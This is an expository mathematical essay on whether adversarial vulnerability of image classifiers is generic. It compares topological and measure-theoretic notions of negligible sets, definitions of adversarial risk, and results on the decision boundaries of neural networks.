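# Is adversarial vulnerability generic? Topological and measure-theoretic accounts of where attacks on classifiers exist

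## What would it mean for adversarial examples to be everywhere and yet rare?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. A classifier is a program that gives each input one label, such as "cat" or "aeroplane", from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for small changes to images that would flip the labels given by neural networks that labelled new images well, and found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. The altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

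Random changes do much less harm than deliberate ones. On MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified. Deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as strong left none correctly classified.

Adversarial vulnerability may be a defect of particular networks that better training would remove, or it may be generic, in the mathematical sense of holding in all but exceptional cases. "Exceptional" means different things in topology, which deals with nearness, and measure theory, which deals with size and probability. A set can be negligible in one sense but not the other.

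### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Networks for ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, commonly take 224 × 224 pixels as input, or 150,528 numbers. If every number lies between 0 and 1, an image with n numbers is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Nearly all points in that cube look like television static.

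The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each label, then picks the label with the highest score. A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, and repeats both steps in the next layer (Petersen and Zech, 2024, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). Training sets the weights. The scores divide the cube into decision regions, one for each label. These regions meet along the decision boundary, where two labels tie for the highest score, so changing a point's label means moving the point across this boundary.

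The limit on how far a point may move can be set in l2 or l-infinity distance. The l2 distance between two images is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. The l-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual limit for CIFAR-10, an l-infinity distance of 8/255. This allows each colour value to go up or down by up to eight on the common scale of 256 brightness levels.

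An attacker who uses that allowance on all 3,072 values moves the image by 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.7, in l2 distance. At ImageNet size, the same change per value moves the image by 12.2. The diagonals of the two cubes are about 55 and 388 long, so in both cases the image moves about 3% of the longest possible distance, although no single value changes by much.

Write ε for the allowed distance. An input is vulnerable if it has an adversarial example within distance ε. The adversarial risk is the probability that an input drawn at random from the data is vulnerable, where an input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as vulnerable too:

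Risk(ε) = Pr over x [ some x′ within distance ε of x is an adversarial example for x ].

For ordinary networks this number can be close to one. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, attacked two standard ImageNet networks and succeeded on 94% of the images with one and 97% with the other. Random changes up to ten times as large as the smallest successful attack on each image flipped the label for only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable images.

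### The conjecture of 2013

A network that labels new images well seems, then, to mislabel other inputs very close to them. Szegedy and colleagues closed their paper with a guess at the explanation. They suggested that adversarial examples have extremely low probability, so a test set hardly ever contains one, but that the set of them is "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so one lies near virtually every test image. They added that they did not have a deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

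A set is dense if it has points arbitrarily close to every point in the space. The rational numbers, or fractions, are dense among the real numbers because every interval, however short, contains one. But a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is rational with probability zero.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into an explicit classifier that separates positive from negative numbers. It labels every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly, so on randomly drawn numbers it is right with probability one. It correctly labels √2 as positive, but it labels 1.41421, which is rational and less than four millionths away, as negative. Using more decimal places gives mistakes arbitrarily close to √2, and there are also mistakes arbitrarily close to every other number on the line.

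So mistakes can be everywhere and yet have probability zero, but this example shows it only for one strange rule. Tanay and Griffin object that nobody has explained why training would produce such a rule. A separate mathematical question, which does have an answer, is whether the mistakes of an actual neural network can be literally dense, given that its scores are continuous.

A property weaker than literal density is enough to explain the observations. Suppose a classifier on the numbers from 0 to 1 is wrong on a hundred evenly spaced intervals, each a millionth long. Its error rate is one in ten thousand, but the intervals are about 0.01 apart, so every number lies within 0.005 of a mistake. A set that comes within distance ε of every point is called ε-dense, and ε-density at an imperceptible ε would account for everything that Szegedy and colleagues saw.

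### Where an attack starts and where it ends

In the example with the hundred intervals, the mistakes fill one ten-thousandth of the line and the vulnerable inputs fill all of it. People often confuse these two sets. An attack starts from a vulnerable input, typically an ordinary photograph, and ends at an adversarial example. Adversarial examples can be rare even if nearly every image has one, because the two claims concern different sets.

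If adversarial examples are defined as the classifier's mistakes, the vulnerable inputs are exactly the points within distance ε of a mistake, which form the ε-neighbourhood of the set of mistakes. A tiny set can have an enormous neighbourhood, and this happens more easily in high dimension. Doubling the radius of a ball in n dimensions multiplies its volume by 2ⁿ, which is 2 on a line and about 10⁹²⁵ in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

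Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, measured both how rare errors were and how close they lay to typical points, in a setting where the true labels were known exactly. Their data were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the task was to say which sphere a point came from. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million fresh ones, so a test set of any realistic size would have shown no errors. They then searched for errors by moving along the sphere, which keeps the true label fixed, and found them at an average l2 distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

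### A typical input or a typical classifier

Calling adversarial vulnerability "typical" leaves open what it is typical of. One option is to fix the classifier and draw an image at random, as Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) do in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* They prove that, for any classifier, if the images of a class are spread widely enough through the cube, a random image from that class is very likely to be either mislabelled or vulnerable.

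One can also fix the image and draw the classifier at random. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study convolutional networks, the kind most often used for images, with two labels and random weights. "Most" in the title refers to the draw of the weights. They prove that for any fixed input x with entries between −1 and 1, with probability at least 0.95, a single short step along the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, flips the label. If most entries of x are not close to zero, the step's length is at most a constant times ‖x‖/√n, where ‖x‖ is the l2 length of x and ‖x‖/√n is the typical size of one entry. The attack therefore moves the image about as far in l2 distance as changing one colour value by its own size, but spreads the change over the entire image.

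Averaging connects the two kinds of result. If each image is vulnerable for 95% of networks, then 95% of all image-network pairs are vulnerable, so at least half of the networks are vulnerable on at least 90% of the images. This does not establish that any particular network is vulnerable. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem concerns weights before any training, and training might produce weights in the exceptional 5%. "Most classifiers" can also be defined without a probability distribution over weights, because topology has its own notion of an exceptional classifier.

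### Three definitions of success

A label is wrong only relative to some reference label, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three choices of reference in the literature. Let h be the classifier, c the true labelling (for instance, the label a careful person would give), x the original image and x′ the altered one. Each definition compares h(x′), the classifier's label for the altered image, with a different reference label.

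*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that changing a classifier's label is different from making it wrong. In one example, changing only 20 pixels of an MNIST 3 makes people read it as a 5. Some classifiers made robust to small changes still label it 3, which is now an error, while a perfect classifier would change its label to 5.

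| Definition | x′ is adversarial if | Classifier that still gives 3 | Perfect classifier, which gives 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | no | yes |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | yes | no |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | no | yes |

Two of the three definitions, prediction change and corrupted instance, count a perfect classifier's correct change of label as a successful attack. Both depend on whether the label changes nearby, and a perfect classifier must change its label wherever the truth does. Under the error-region definition, a classifier that agrees with the truth at every point has no mistakes for an attacker to reach, so its adversarial risk is zero at every distance.

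Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, give an extreme case in which the inputs are strings of bits and the true label is whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. The perfect classifier therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 if the attacker may flip even one bit, but its error-region risk is 0 however many bits the attacker may flip. They prefer the error-region definition for this reason.

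"Perfect" has to mean correct at every point, however, not just on the data. The classifier that mislabels the rational numbers is right with probability one, yet every input is vulnerable, even in the error-region sense. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a less exotic example, in which images contain lines whose direction determines the class. A linear classifier can reach perfect accuracy on these images by relying on a slight bias in the pixel values, and a small change to that bias flips its label without changing the lines.

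The definitions can also require very different amounts of change. Diochnos and colleagues work this out for rules that output "yes" when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule requires 5 bits to be 1, and an algorithm has learned a rule that requires those 5 and 95 others. On a random string the learned rule almost always outputs "no", and an attacker has to switch on about 50 bits on average to change that. The learned rule therefore looks very robust by the prediction-change definition. But at most six changes are enough to produce a mistake, because switching on the 5 relevant bits makes the true answer "yes" while the learned rule almost always still outputs "no". FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, often produces rules with many unnecessary conditions like this.

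The three definitions coincide if the classifier labels the original correctly, so that h(x) = c(x), and a small change never alters the true label, so that c(x′) = c(x). Diochnos and colleagues call the second assumption truth proximity. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that both assumptions nearly hold in practice for accurate classifiers and small changes.

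The assumption that a small change leaves the correct label intact seems right for changes too small to see, but it is less secure at the distances in actual use. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a standard battery of attacks against their most robust CIFAR-10 network, within the usual limit of 8/255, and showed people the images that fooled it. From this small study they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues examined an MNIST network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, it would give the correct label and keep it under any change of up to 0.4 in l-infinity distance. On images that they altered by hand within that limit, the network agreed with human labellers 12% of the time. The guarantee was sound, but it ensured only that the network's label would stay the same, even if the picture no longer showed the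 same digit.

A smaller limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because pixel distance is a crude measure of what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an l2 distance of 19 from the original. Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch plainly visible. They also prove that building a distance measure that is always consistent with the true labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

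Researchers still tend to use corrupted instance or prediction change, because the data set supplies c(x) but nobody has a formula for c(x′). *SDM* (2026), a paper on testing robustness, counts an altered image as adversarial when the classifier gives its highest score to any label other than the original's true label. Shafahi and colleagues also compare the classifier's output with the class the original came from.

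The choice of definition affects what a theorem can prove. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out, results under the error-region definition apply only to classifiers that make some mistakes, while the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues also covers perfect classifiers. But a perfect classifier's decision boundary is the true boundary between the classes, so a proof that nearly every image lies close to it is a proof about the classes. It shows that a small change to its pixels can turn a typical member of one class into a member of another.

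## How can a set be negligible in topology but not in measure?

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which are negligible in both topology and measure theory. The comparison is slightly misleading because many sets are negligible in only one sense, and some of these are as large as possible in the other.

### Two kinds of small set

A set of numbers is nowhere dense if every interval contains a smaller interval that misses the set. The whole numbers are an example. Oxtoby (1971), in *Measure and Category*, describes a nowhere dense set as "full of holes". In higher dimensions, balls replace intervals.

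A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. A single point is nowhere dense and there are countably many rationals, so the rationals are meagre even though they are dense. The complement of a meagre set is comeagre. In topology, a property is generic if it holds on a comeagre set.

A set is null if intervals of arbitrarily small total length can cover it. A number drawn uniformly from an interval lands in a given null set with probability zero.

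The two notions obey similar rules. Every subset of a negligible set is negligible, and so is every countable union of negligible sets. No interval is negligible. This last rule is unsurprising for null sets, since intervals that cover [0, 1] must have a total length of at least 1. For meagre sets, it is the Baire category theorem ("first category" is an older name for "meagre"). It needs an argument because a countable union of nowhere dense sets can be dense; the rationals are an example.

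The proof starts with any interval and any list of nowhere dense sets A₁, A₂, A₃, .... We can choose a closed interval inside the given one that misses A₁, then a closed interval inside that one that misses A₂, and so on. Nested closed intervals always share at least one point, and this point lies in none of the listed sets. So the sets do not fill the interval, and every comeagre set has points in every interval.

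Without this theorem, a property could be generic even if no point had it. This happens in the space of rational numbers, where the whole space is meagre and so every property is generic. The proof fails there because nested intervals can close in on a missing irrational number. It works in any complete space, roughly one with no missing points, even if its points are functions. Banach used the theorem to show that a generic continuous function has no derivative anywhere.

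A game gives another way to picture meagre sets. Two players take turns choosing closed intervals, each inside the last, and the second player tries to ensure that no point of a given set lies in all of them. In the lecture slides *Measure and Category*, Csörnyei proves that the second player can guarantee this exactly when the set is meagre. A null set, by contrast, is one that a randomly drawn point avoids with probability 1.

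### An interval around every rational

We can list the rational numbers from 0 to 1 in order of denominator: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. We place an open interval of length 0.01/2ᵏ around the k-th number. The lengths, 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and so on, add up to 0.01. Let U be the part of [0, 1] that the intervals cover.

U is open, because it is a union of open intervals, and dense, because it contains every rational. Its measure is at most 0.01. Every open interval contains a rational, and therefore a short interval of U around that rational, so the complement of U is nowhere dense. Yet the complement has measure at least 0.99, so a number drawn uniformly from the unit interval has at least a 99% chance of falling in it.

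U leaves out some numbers, even though it includes an interval around every fraction. One of them is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. A little algebra shows that it differs from every fraction p/q between 0 and 1 by more than 1/(3.5q²). The interval around p/q reaches at most 0.005/2^q to either side, which is always less than that distance and shrinks much faster as q grows.

Every point outside U has points of U arbitrarily close to it, so the complement of U is also U's boundary. The boundary of an open set is always nowhere dense but can have positive measure, according to the Tel Aviv University lecture notes on measure and category. If a rule gave one label to inputs in U and another to all other inputs, at least 99% of inputs would lie on the boundary between the two labels.

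Repeating the construction with 0.005, 0.0025 and so on in place of 0.01 gives a sequence of open sets. Let N be the set of numbers that lie in all of them. N is null, because it fits inside sets of arbitrarily small measure. Its complement, M, is the union of countably many nowhere dense sets, so M is meagre and N is comeagre. N contains many numbers besides the rationals. If it contained only the rationals, it would be meagre, and [0, 1] would be a union of two meagre sets, which Baire's theorem rules out.

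So the interval splits into a meagre set M of measure 1 and a comeagre set N of measure zero. Oxtoby proves the corresponding result for the whole line and sees nothing paradoxical in a set being small in one sense and large in another. Ott and Yorke (2005) show in *Prevalence* that the same construction works in n dimensions with balls.

Images are not spread uniformly through their cube, but the two notions of negligibility still disagree. For any probability distribution in which no single image has positive probability, the probability of a ball around an image falls to zero as the ball shrinks. Each point of a countable dense set can therefore be given a ball small enough that the total probability stays below 0.01. *Category Measure Spaces* (Oxtoby, 1980) relies on a general form of this disagreement.

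Sets like this arise naturally, for example from the binary digits of ordinary numbers. The digits of a random number behave like coin tosses, so with probability one the share of 1s tends to a half. For a generic number, the share never settles and comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often, as Ott and Yorke and Tel Aviv University's *Measure and category* (2013) both explain. Any finite string of digits can continue with a run of 1s long enough to push the share above 99%, and then with a still longer run of 0s that brings it below 1%. The set of numbers whose share swings this way after any given digit therefore contains an open dense set, and Baire's theorem combines the countably many conditions. A number drawn at random has probability zero of showing this generic behaviour.

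Hunt, Sauer and Yorke (1992) collect more cases in *Prevalence*, several of them from dynamical systems. One is Arnold's model of a point moving round a circle, in which each step adds a fixed angle and a small correction that depends on the point's position. For any small positive correction strength, the fixed angles that produce a stable cycle form an open dense set, but the measure of that set tends to zero as the correction weakens.

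### Spaces of functions

A classifier's scores are functions of the image, so a claim about typical classifiers requires a definition of a negligible set of functions. Baire's theorem applies to the space of continuous functions on the cube, but Lebesgue measure, which extends length, area and volume to n dimensions, has no useful counterpart there.

Hunt and colleagues explain why. Suppose a measure, like volume, stayed the same when a set moved without changing shape. Take a ball of radius r in the space of functions, meaning all functions that differ from a given function by less than r at every point, and suppose its measure is finite. Infinitely many non-overlapping balls of radius r/4 fit inside it. Each one's centre is the given function plus a bump of height 0.6r, with each bump in a separate place. Any two centres differ by 0.6r somewhere, so the small balls do not overlap.

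If the large ball has finite measure, each small ball must have measure zero, because infinitely many disjoint small balls of equal measure fit inside it. Countably many small balls cover the whole space, so the space also has measure zero. The only alternative is that every ball has infinite measure. The argument fails in n dimensions because at most 4ⁿ disjoint small balls fit inside the large one.

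Hunt and colleagues therefore do without a volume. They work with random perturbations, and call a set S of functions shy if some probability distribution μ, confined to a compact set of functions, satisfies

Pr over p drawn from μ [ f + p lies in S ] = 0, for every function f.

A compact set is one that is closed and can be covered, for any radius, by finitely many balls of that radius. The formula applies to sets that can be built from open sets by countable operations, and any subset of a shy set is also shy. The complement of a shy set is prevalent. So a property is prevalent if we can choose one distribution of random perturbations such that adding a perturbation drawn from it to any function gives, with probability one, a function with the property.

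Functions whose average over [0, 1] is zero form a shy set, for example. Adding a random constant between 0 and 1 to any function makes its average zero for at most one value of the constant. In n dimensions, the shy sets are exactly the null sets, and a countable union of shy sets is shy in any dimension, finite or infinite. Prevalence thus extends "almost every" to functions. Christensen had already developed this idea in the 1970s, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledged in an addendum.

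The topological and measure-theoretic notions can differ as sharply for functions as they do for numbers. Continuous functions with no derivative anywhere are both generic and prevalent, but generic and prevalent functions differ in how rough they are. *The Hausdorff dimension of graphs of prevalent continuous functions* (Fraser and Hyde, 2011) compares their roughness using a dimension that is 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a filled region. The graph of a topologically generic function has dimension 1, the lowest possible value, and that of a prevalent function has dimension 2, the highest.

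A prevalent set can also have probability 0. Stinchcombe (2001), in *The gap between probability and prevalence*, proves that for any probability distribution on an infinite-dimensional space of this kind, some shy set has probability 1. A function drawn at random from any such distribution therefore almost surely falls in a set that is negligible in the sense of prevalence.

The functions that neural networks compute are negligible among all continuous functions, in both topology and measure. A network with a fixed layout has finitely many weights, and Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) show in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that its function varies continuously with them. Countably many compact sets therefore contain every function the layout can produce, and compact sets in an infinite-dimensional space are both shy and nowhere dense.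 So a result about almost every continuous function may hold for no network. Stinchcombe (2002) warns in *Some Genericity Analyses in Nonparametric Statistics* that a set can look small only because the surrounding space is too large.

### What a tester or an attacker learns

The chance that a random test finds a mistake depends only on the measure of the set of mistakes. If a classifier passes n independent random tests without a mistake, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. For the network of Gilmer and colleagues, which made no errors on 20 million fresh points, this bound is about 1.5 in ten million. If a classifier's mistakes form a null set, it passes every such test with probability one, whether the mistakes are dense or occur at a single point.

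Density guarantees that there is a mistake within any distance of an input, but it doesn't determine how much space the mistakes take up there. Suppose a classifier's mistakes are exactly the set U and the original input is 1/√2. Within 0.01 of this input, the simplest fraction is 5/7, which is 18th on the list, and the interval around it makes up nearly all of U in that range. Random changes of up to 0.01 produce a mistake about twice in a million tries. Within 0.001, the simplest fraction is 29/41, which is 520th on the list, and the chance of a mistake drops to about 1 in 10¹⁵⁶.

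*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) gives two definitions of robustness that lead to different results for this example. Adversarial robustness requires that no input within the allowed distance has a wrong label. Probabilistic robustness requires only that the share of wrongly labelled inputs within that distance stays below a chosen cap. With a cap of one in a thousand, 1/√2 passes the probabilistic test at distances of 0.01 and 0.001 but fails the adversarial test at every distance. Estimating such shares by sampling is established practice, which *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) traces to 2019 work by Webb and colleagues.

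Even though the mistakes have small measure, an attacker who knows how U arose can find some with three lines of arithmetic, whereas a random search would never finish. Starting from 2/3 and repeatedly replacing p/q with (p + q)/(2p + q) gives 5/7, 12/17 and 29/41, each a mistake and each closer to 1/√2 than the last.

In other cases, a misclassified input lies close to the original, but no practical method will find it. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, build such a case by attaching a short digital signature to every input. Their classifier checks the signature and refuses to give a label if it does not match. Altered inputs with valid signatures and wrong labels exist close to the originals, because replacing a short signature changes the input only slightly. An attacker with unlimited computing time can find them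 by trying every signature, but a realistic attacker would have to forge one, which standard cryptographic assumptions rule out. The paper also constructs a task with two labels in which the classifier must always give a label. Realistic attackers almost never succeed on this task, while attackers with unlimited computing time succeed about half the time.

These tasks are artificial, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether image classifiers could benefit similarly. But the tasks show that the existence of adversarial examples does not determine how much computation an attack needs. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) goes further and treats adversarial examples that nobody can efficiently find as "not an issue".

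Robustness also depends on distance, which neither notion of smallness measures. Stretching or shrinking the whole space keeps meagre sets meagre and null sets null, but it can change whether a guarantee at distance ε holds. The sets below all lie in [0, 1], and the last column gives the distance within which an attacker could reach the set from any starting point.

| Set | In topology | Measure | Greatest distance of any number from the set |
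|---|---|---|---|
| The multiples of 0.01 | nowhere dense | 0 | 0.005 |
| The interval from 0 to 0.01 | not meagre | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| U | open and dense | at most 0.01 | 0 |
| Complement of U | nowhere dense | at least 0.99 | less than 0.01 |
| N | comeagre | 0 | 0 |
| M | meagre | 1 | 0 |

When inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, a classifier that errs only at multiples of 0.01 has a set of mistakes that is negligible both topologically and in measure, yet every input is vulnerable to changes of up to 0.005. If the mistakes instead fill the interval from 0 to 0.01, they are negligible in neither sense, but 98.5% of inputs are safe from changes of that size.

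## Can the mistakes of a neural network be dense and have measure zero?

No training method could give a neural network mistakes that are dense but have measure zero, because a network's scores are continuous functions of its input. Tanay and Griffin asked why training would ever produce a rule like their example, which mislabels exactly the rational numbers. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested only that the high non-linearity of deep networks makes low-probability "pockets" of error possible.

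The paper by Szegedy and colleagues shows that the function a neural network computes is continuous in the mathematical sense, although they describe it as "fairly discontinuous". For each layer, they calculate a limit on how much the layer can stretch the l2 distance between two inputs, and the product of these limits is a limit for the whole network. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the limits for the eight layers with weights run from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000. This limit is easily large enough to allow adversarial examples, but any finite limit means that the network's scores change continuously with its input.

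### Why a mistake takes up space

Suppose a label has the highest score at some point, exceeding the next highest by m > 0. Because the scores are continuous, every score changes by less than m/2 within some ball around the point, so the same label still has the highest score throughout that ball. The set of inputs where a given label's score is strictly highest is therefore open, which is why Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) define decision regions this way in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*.

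If a network stretches l2 distances by a factor of at most L, and the winning label leads by m at some input, that label cannot change within a distance of m/(√2 L) from the input. With m = 1 and L = 790,000, this distance is about nine ten-millionths. A ball of that radius has positive volume, though it takes up almost none of a 150,528-dimensional cube.

If a wrong label scores strictly higher than every other label at an adversarial example, and the true label is constant near that example, then a ball of mistakes surrounds it. The condition on the true label is necessary. Even a constant classifier could have a dense null set of mistakes if the true label at the rational numbers differed from the true label everywhere else, though nobody expects the content of pictures to vary in this way.

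Disjoint, non-empty open regions also cannot be dense, because a dense set meets every non-empty open set. In Tanay and Griffin's classifier, both labels are dense along the whole line, so choosing the label with the strictly higher continuous score cannot reproduce it.

### Ties

If two labels tie on many inputs, neither strictly wins there, and a classifier's mistakes can be dense but rare. The set U from earlier is open and dense in the interval from 0 to 1 but has measure at most 0.01. Suppose the first label's score is zero everywhere and the second label's score at x is the distance from x to the nearest point outside U. Both scores are continuous. The second label strictly wins on U, and the labels tie everywhere else. Common software breaks ties by choosing the label listed first, so this classifier gives the second label on U and the first label everywhere else. If the first label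 is always correct, the mistakes are dense and make up at most 1% of inputs.

These mistakes are rare, but they do not have measure zero. If a classifier has continuous scores and breaks ties by a fixed order of labels, its mistakes cannot both be dense and have measure zero. The proof starts with a ball in which c is the correct label for every point.

- If some other label strictly beats c at even one point of the ball, it also does so on a smaller ball around that point. The mistakes then have positive volume.
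- If no label strictly beats c anywhere in the ball, the only mistakes are points where c ties with a label earlier in the order. By continuity, a limit of such points is another such point, so the mistakes form a closed set within the ball. A closed set that is dense in a ball fills it, and again the mistakes have positive volume.

The classifier built from U also depends on a coincidence, since scores must tie exactly on 99% of inputs. Let g be the difference between two scores. The sets on which g takes different values do not overlap, and the whole cube has volume 1, so at most ten values of g can each be taken on a tenth of the cube or more, at most a hundred on a hundredth or more, and so on. Therefore, g can take only countably many values on sets of positive volume.

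The last layer of a network usually adds a constant, called a bias, to each score. Raising the first score by b moves the ties to the points where g = −b, so for all but countably many values of b, the ties between these two labels form a null set. This set is also closed, because g is continuous, and a closed null set is nowhere dense because it contains no ball. The boundary is then negligible in both topology and measure. The argument applies separately to each of the 45 pairs of labels in CIFAR-10, or the 499,500 in ImageNet.

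In the example, if the second score is lowered by 0.0001, the second label wins only on five short intervals, around 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, so the region where it wins is no longer dense.

Standard networks have even fewer exceptional biases. Many smooth activation functions, the nonlinear functions between layers, are real analytic, meaning that a power series gives their values near every point. When a network's activation functions are analytic, so are its scores. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) cites a theorem of Mityagin that an analytic function is zero only on a null set, unless it is zero everywhere. Two analytic scores therefore tie only on a null set, unless they are identical. According to *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* (2023), the zero set of an analytic function that is not zero everywhere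 is also closed, and near any point it consists of finitely many surfaces of lower dimension.

The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It is not analytic, because it has a corner at zero. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) studies ReLU networks that choose between two labels by comparing one output with a threshold. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided cells, and its output is linear on each cell. For all but finitely many thresholds, the decision boundary crosses each cell it meets in a single flat piece, one dimension lower than the cell.

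The exceptional thresholds come from cells on which the output is constant. For example, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is zero wherever both inputs are negative, so a threshold of zero produces ties on a quarter of the plane. Any positive threshold produces ties only along a bent line. Even at exceptional thresholds, the ties are nothing like the complement of U, because *Local and global topological complexity measures of ReLU neural network functions* (2022) shows that they always form a finite union of flat-sided pieces.

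*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) observes that most machine-learning methods assume that the decision boundary has measure zero. For neural networks, this follows from continuity in all but exceptional cases. An input drawn from a distribution with a density then lies off the boundary with probability one, at some positive distance from the nearest input with a different label. The conjecture that adversarial examples come arbitrarily close to virtually every image is therefore false if taken literally.

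### Dense at a given distance

The mistakes can still be ε-dense, like the hundred short intervals described earlier. If those intervals are widened to 0.0001, with their centres still 0.01 apart, the mistakes cover 1% of the line. Mistakes can also fill 1% of the cube of images if they form strips that depend on a single colour value. Changing that value by 0.005, or little more than one brightness level, is then enough to turn any image into a mistake.

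A small ReLU network can compute this classifier, since three units are enough to make the score rise and fall once. Continuity allows thin strips as long as the scores change steeply across them. For the wrong label to lead by 1 in the middle of a strip, the difference between the scores must rise by at least 1 and fall back within the strip's width of 0.0001, which takes a slope of at least 20,000. That is far below the limit of 790,000 for AlexNet, so the stretching limits of real networks do not rule out mistakes this thin and closely spaced.

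An 8-bit image allows only 256 levels for each colour value, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10 size. Because this set is finite, it has measure zero and is nowhere dense in the cube. A classifier could therefore mislabel every image that a computer can store in this format and still be right almost everywhere in the cube.

Density has no useful meaning within the finite set either, because two different images always differ by at least 1/255 in some value. The number of images a classifier gets wrong is still meaningful, and so is how far the other images are from those. Some robustness bounds for finite image spaces use such counts directly.

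Counts and distances for stored values can differ greatly from their continuous versions. If the strips are centred on the multiples of 0.01, only six of the 256 levels fall inside a strip: 0, 51, 102, 153, 204 and 255. Level 25 is then 25 levels from the nearest mistake, a distance of 0.098 instead of 0.005. Moving every strip to the right by 0.0001 leaves no level inside any of them. The classifier is then vulnerable almost everywhere on the continuous line but makes no mistakes on stored values. Computers also round the scores, which matters when proving that a label cannot change.

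### Isolated pockets or a nearby surface

The word "pockets" suggests small, separate regions of error scattered around each image. Tanay and Griffin prefer another explanation, in which images occupy a thin sheet in the cube and a large, continuous decision boundary runs close to it. Both arrangements would put an adversarial example near every image.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for the difference around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image they searched for the shortest change that flips the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and continued until they had 50 mutually perpendicular changes. They did this for an ordinary network and for one that had undergone adversarial training, which means its training data included adversarial examples. The table, calculated from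 the accuracies they report, shows how many of the 100 images have labels that flip under a change of a given l2 length.

| l2 length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
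| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by about one brightness level. For the ordinary network, 89 of the 100 images had a change of length 0.25 or less even in the tenth direction. Paiton and colleagues also tried random directions between the perpendicular ones and found that the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they included more dimensions. They conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated.

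The shape of the boundary is also evidence against small round pockets. The near side of such a pocket would bulge towards the image, but the boundaries of ordinary networks curved away from it on average.

The short distances are solid evidence, because a search like this can overestimate the distance to the boundary but cannot underestimate it. The evidence about the space between the chosen directions is weaker. Paiton and colleagues recorded a distance only if the boundary point was a valid image, which for the ordinary network was true of as few as 40% of the random directions. The 50 dimensions are also a small part of the 3,072, and the search picked them because the boundary was close there. Still, a boundary that comes this near in ten or more perpendicular directions does not look like scattered specks.

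For some networks, isolated pockets are impossible. Nguyen and colleagues prove that every decision region is connected, meaning that a path inside the region joins any two of its points, under three conditions:

- no hidden layer has more units than the layer before it;
- the weight matrices of the hidden layers have full rank, which fails only on a null set of weights;
- the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value.

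Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, meets the last condition, but ordinary ReLU does not. Many image networks also fail the first condition. For example, the first layer of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, turns 150,528 numbers into 802,816.

Even connected regions would not make a network robust. Two interlocking combs are each connected, but every point on the teeth of one is close to the other.

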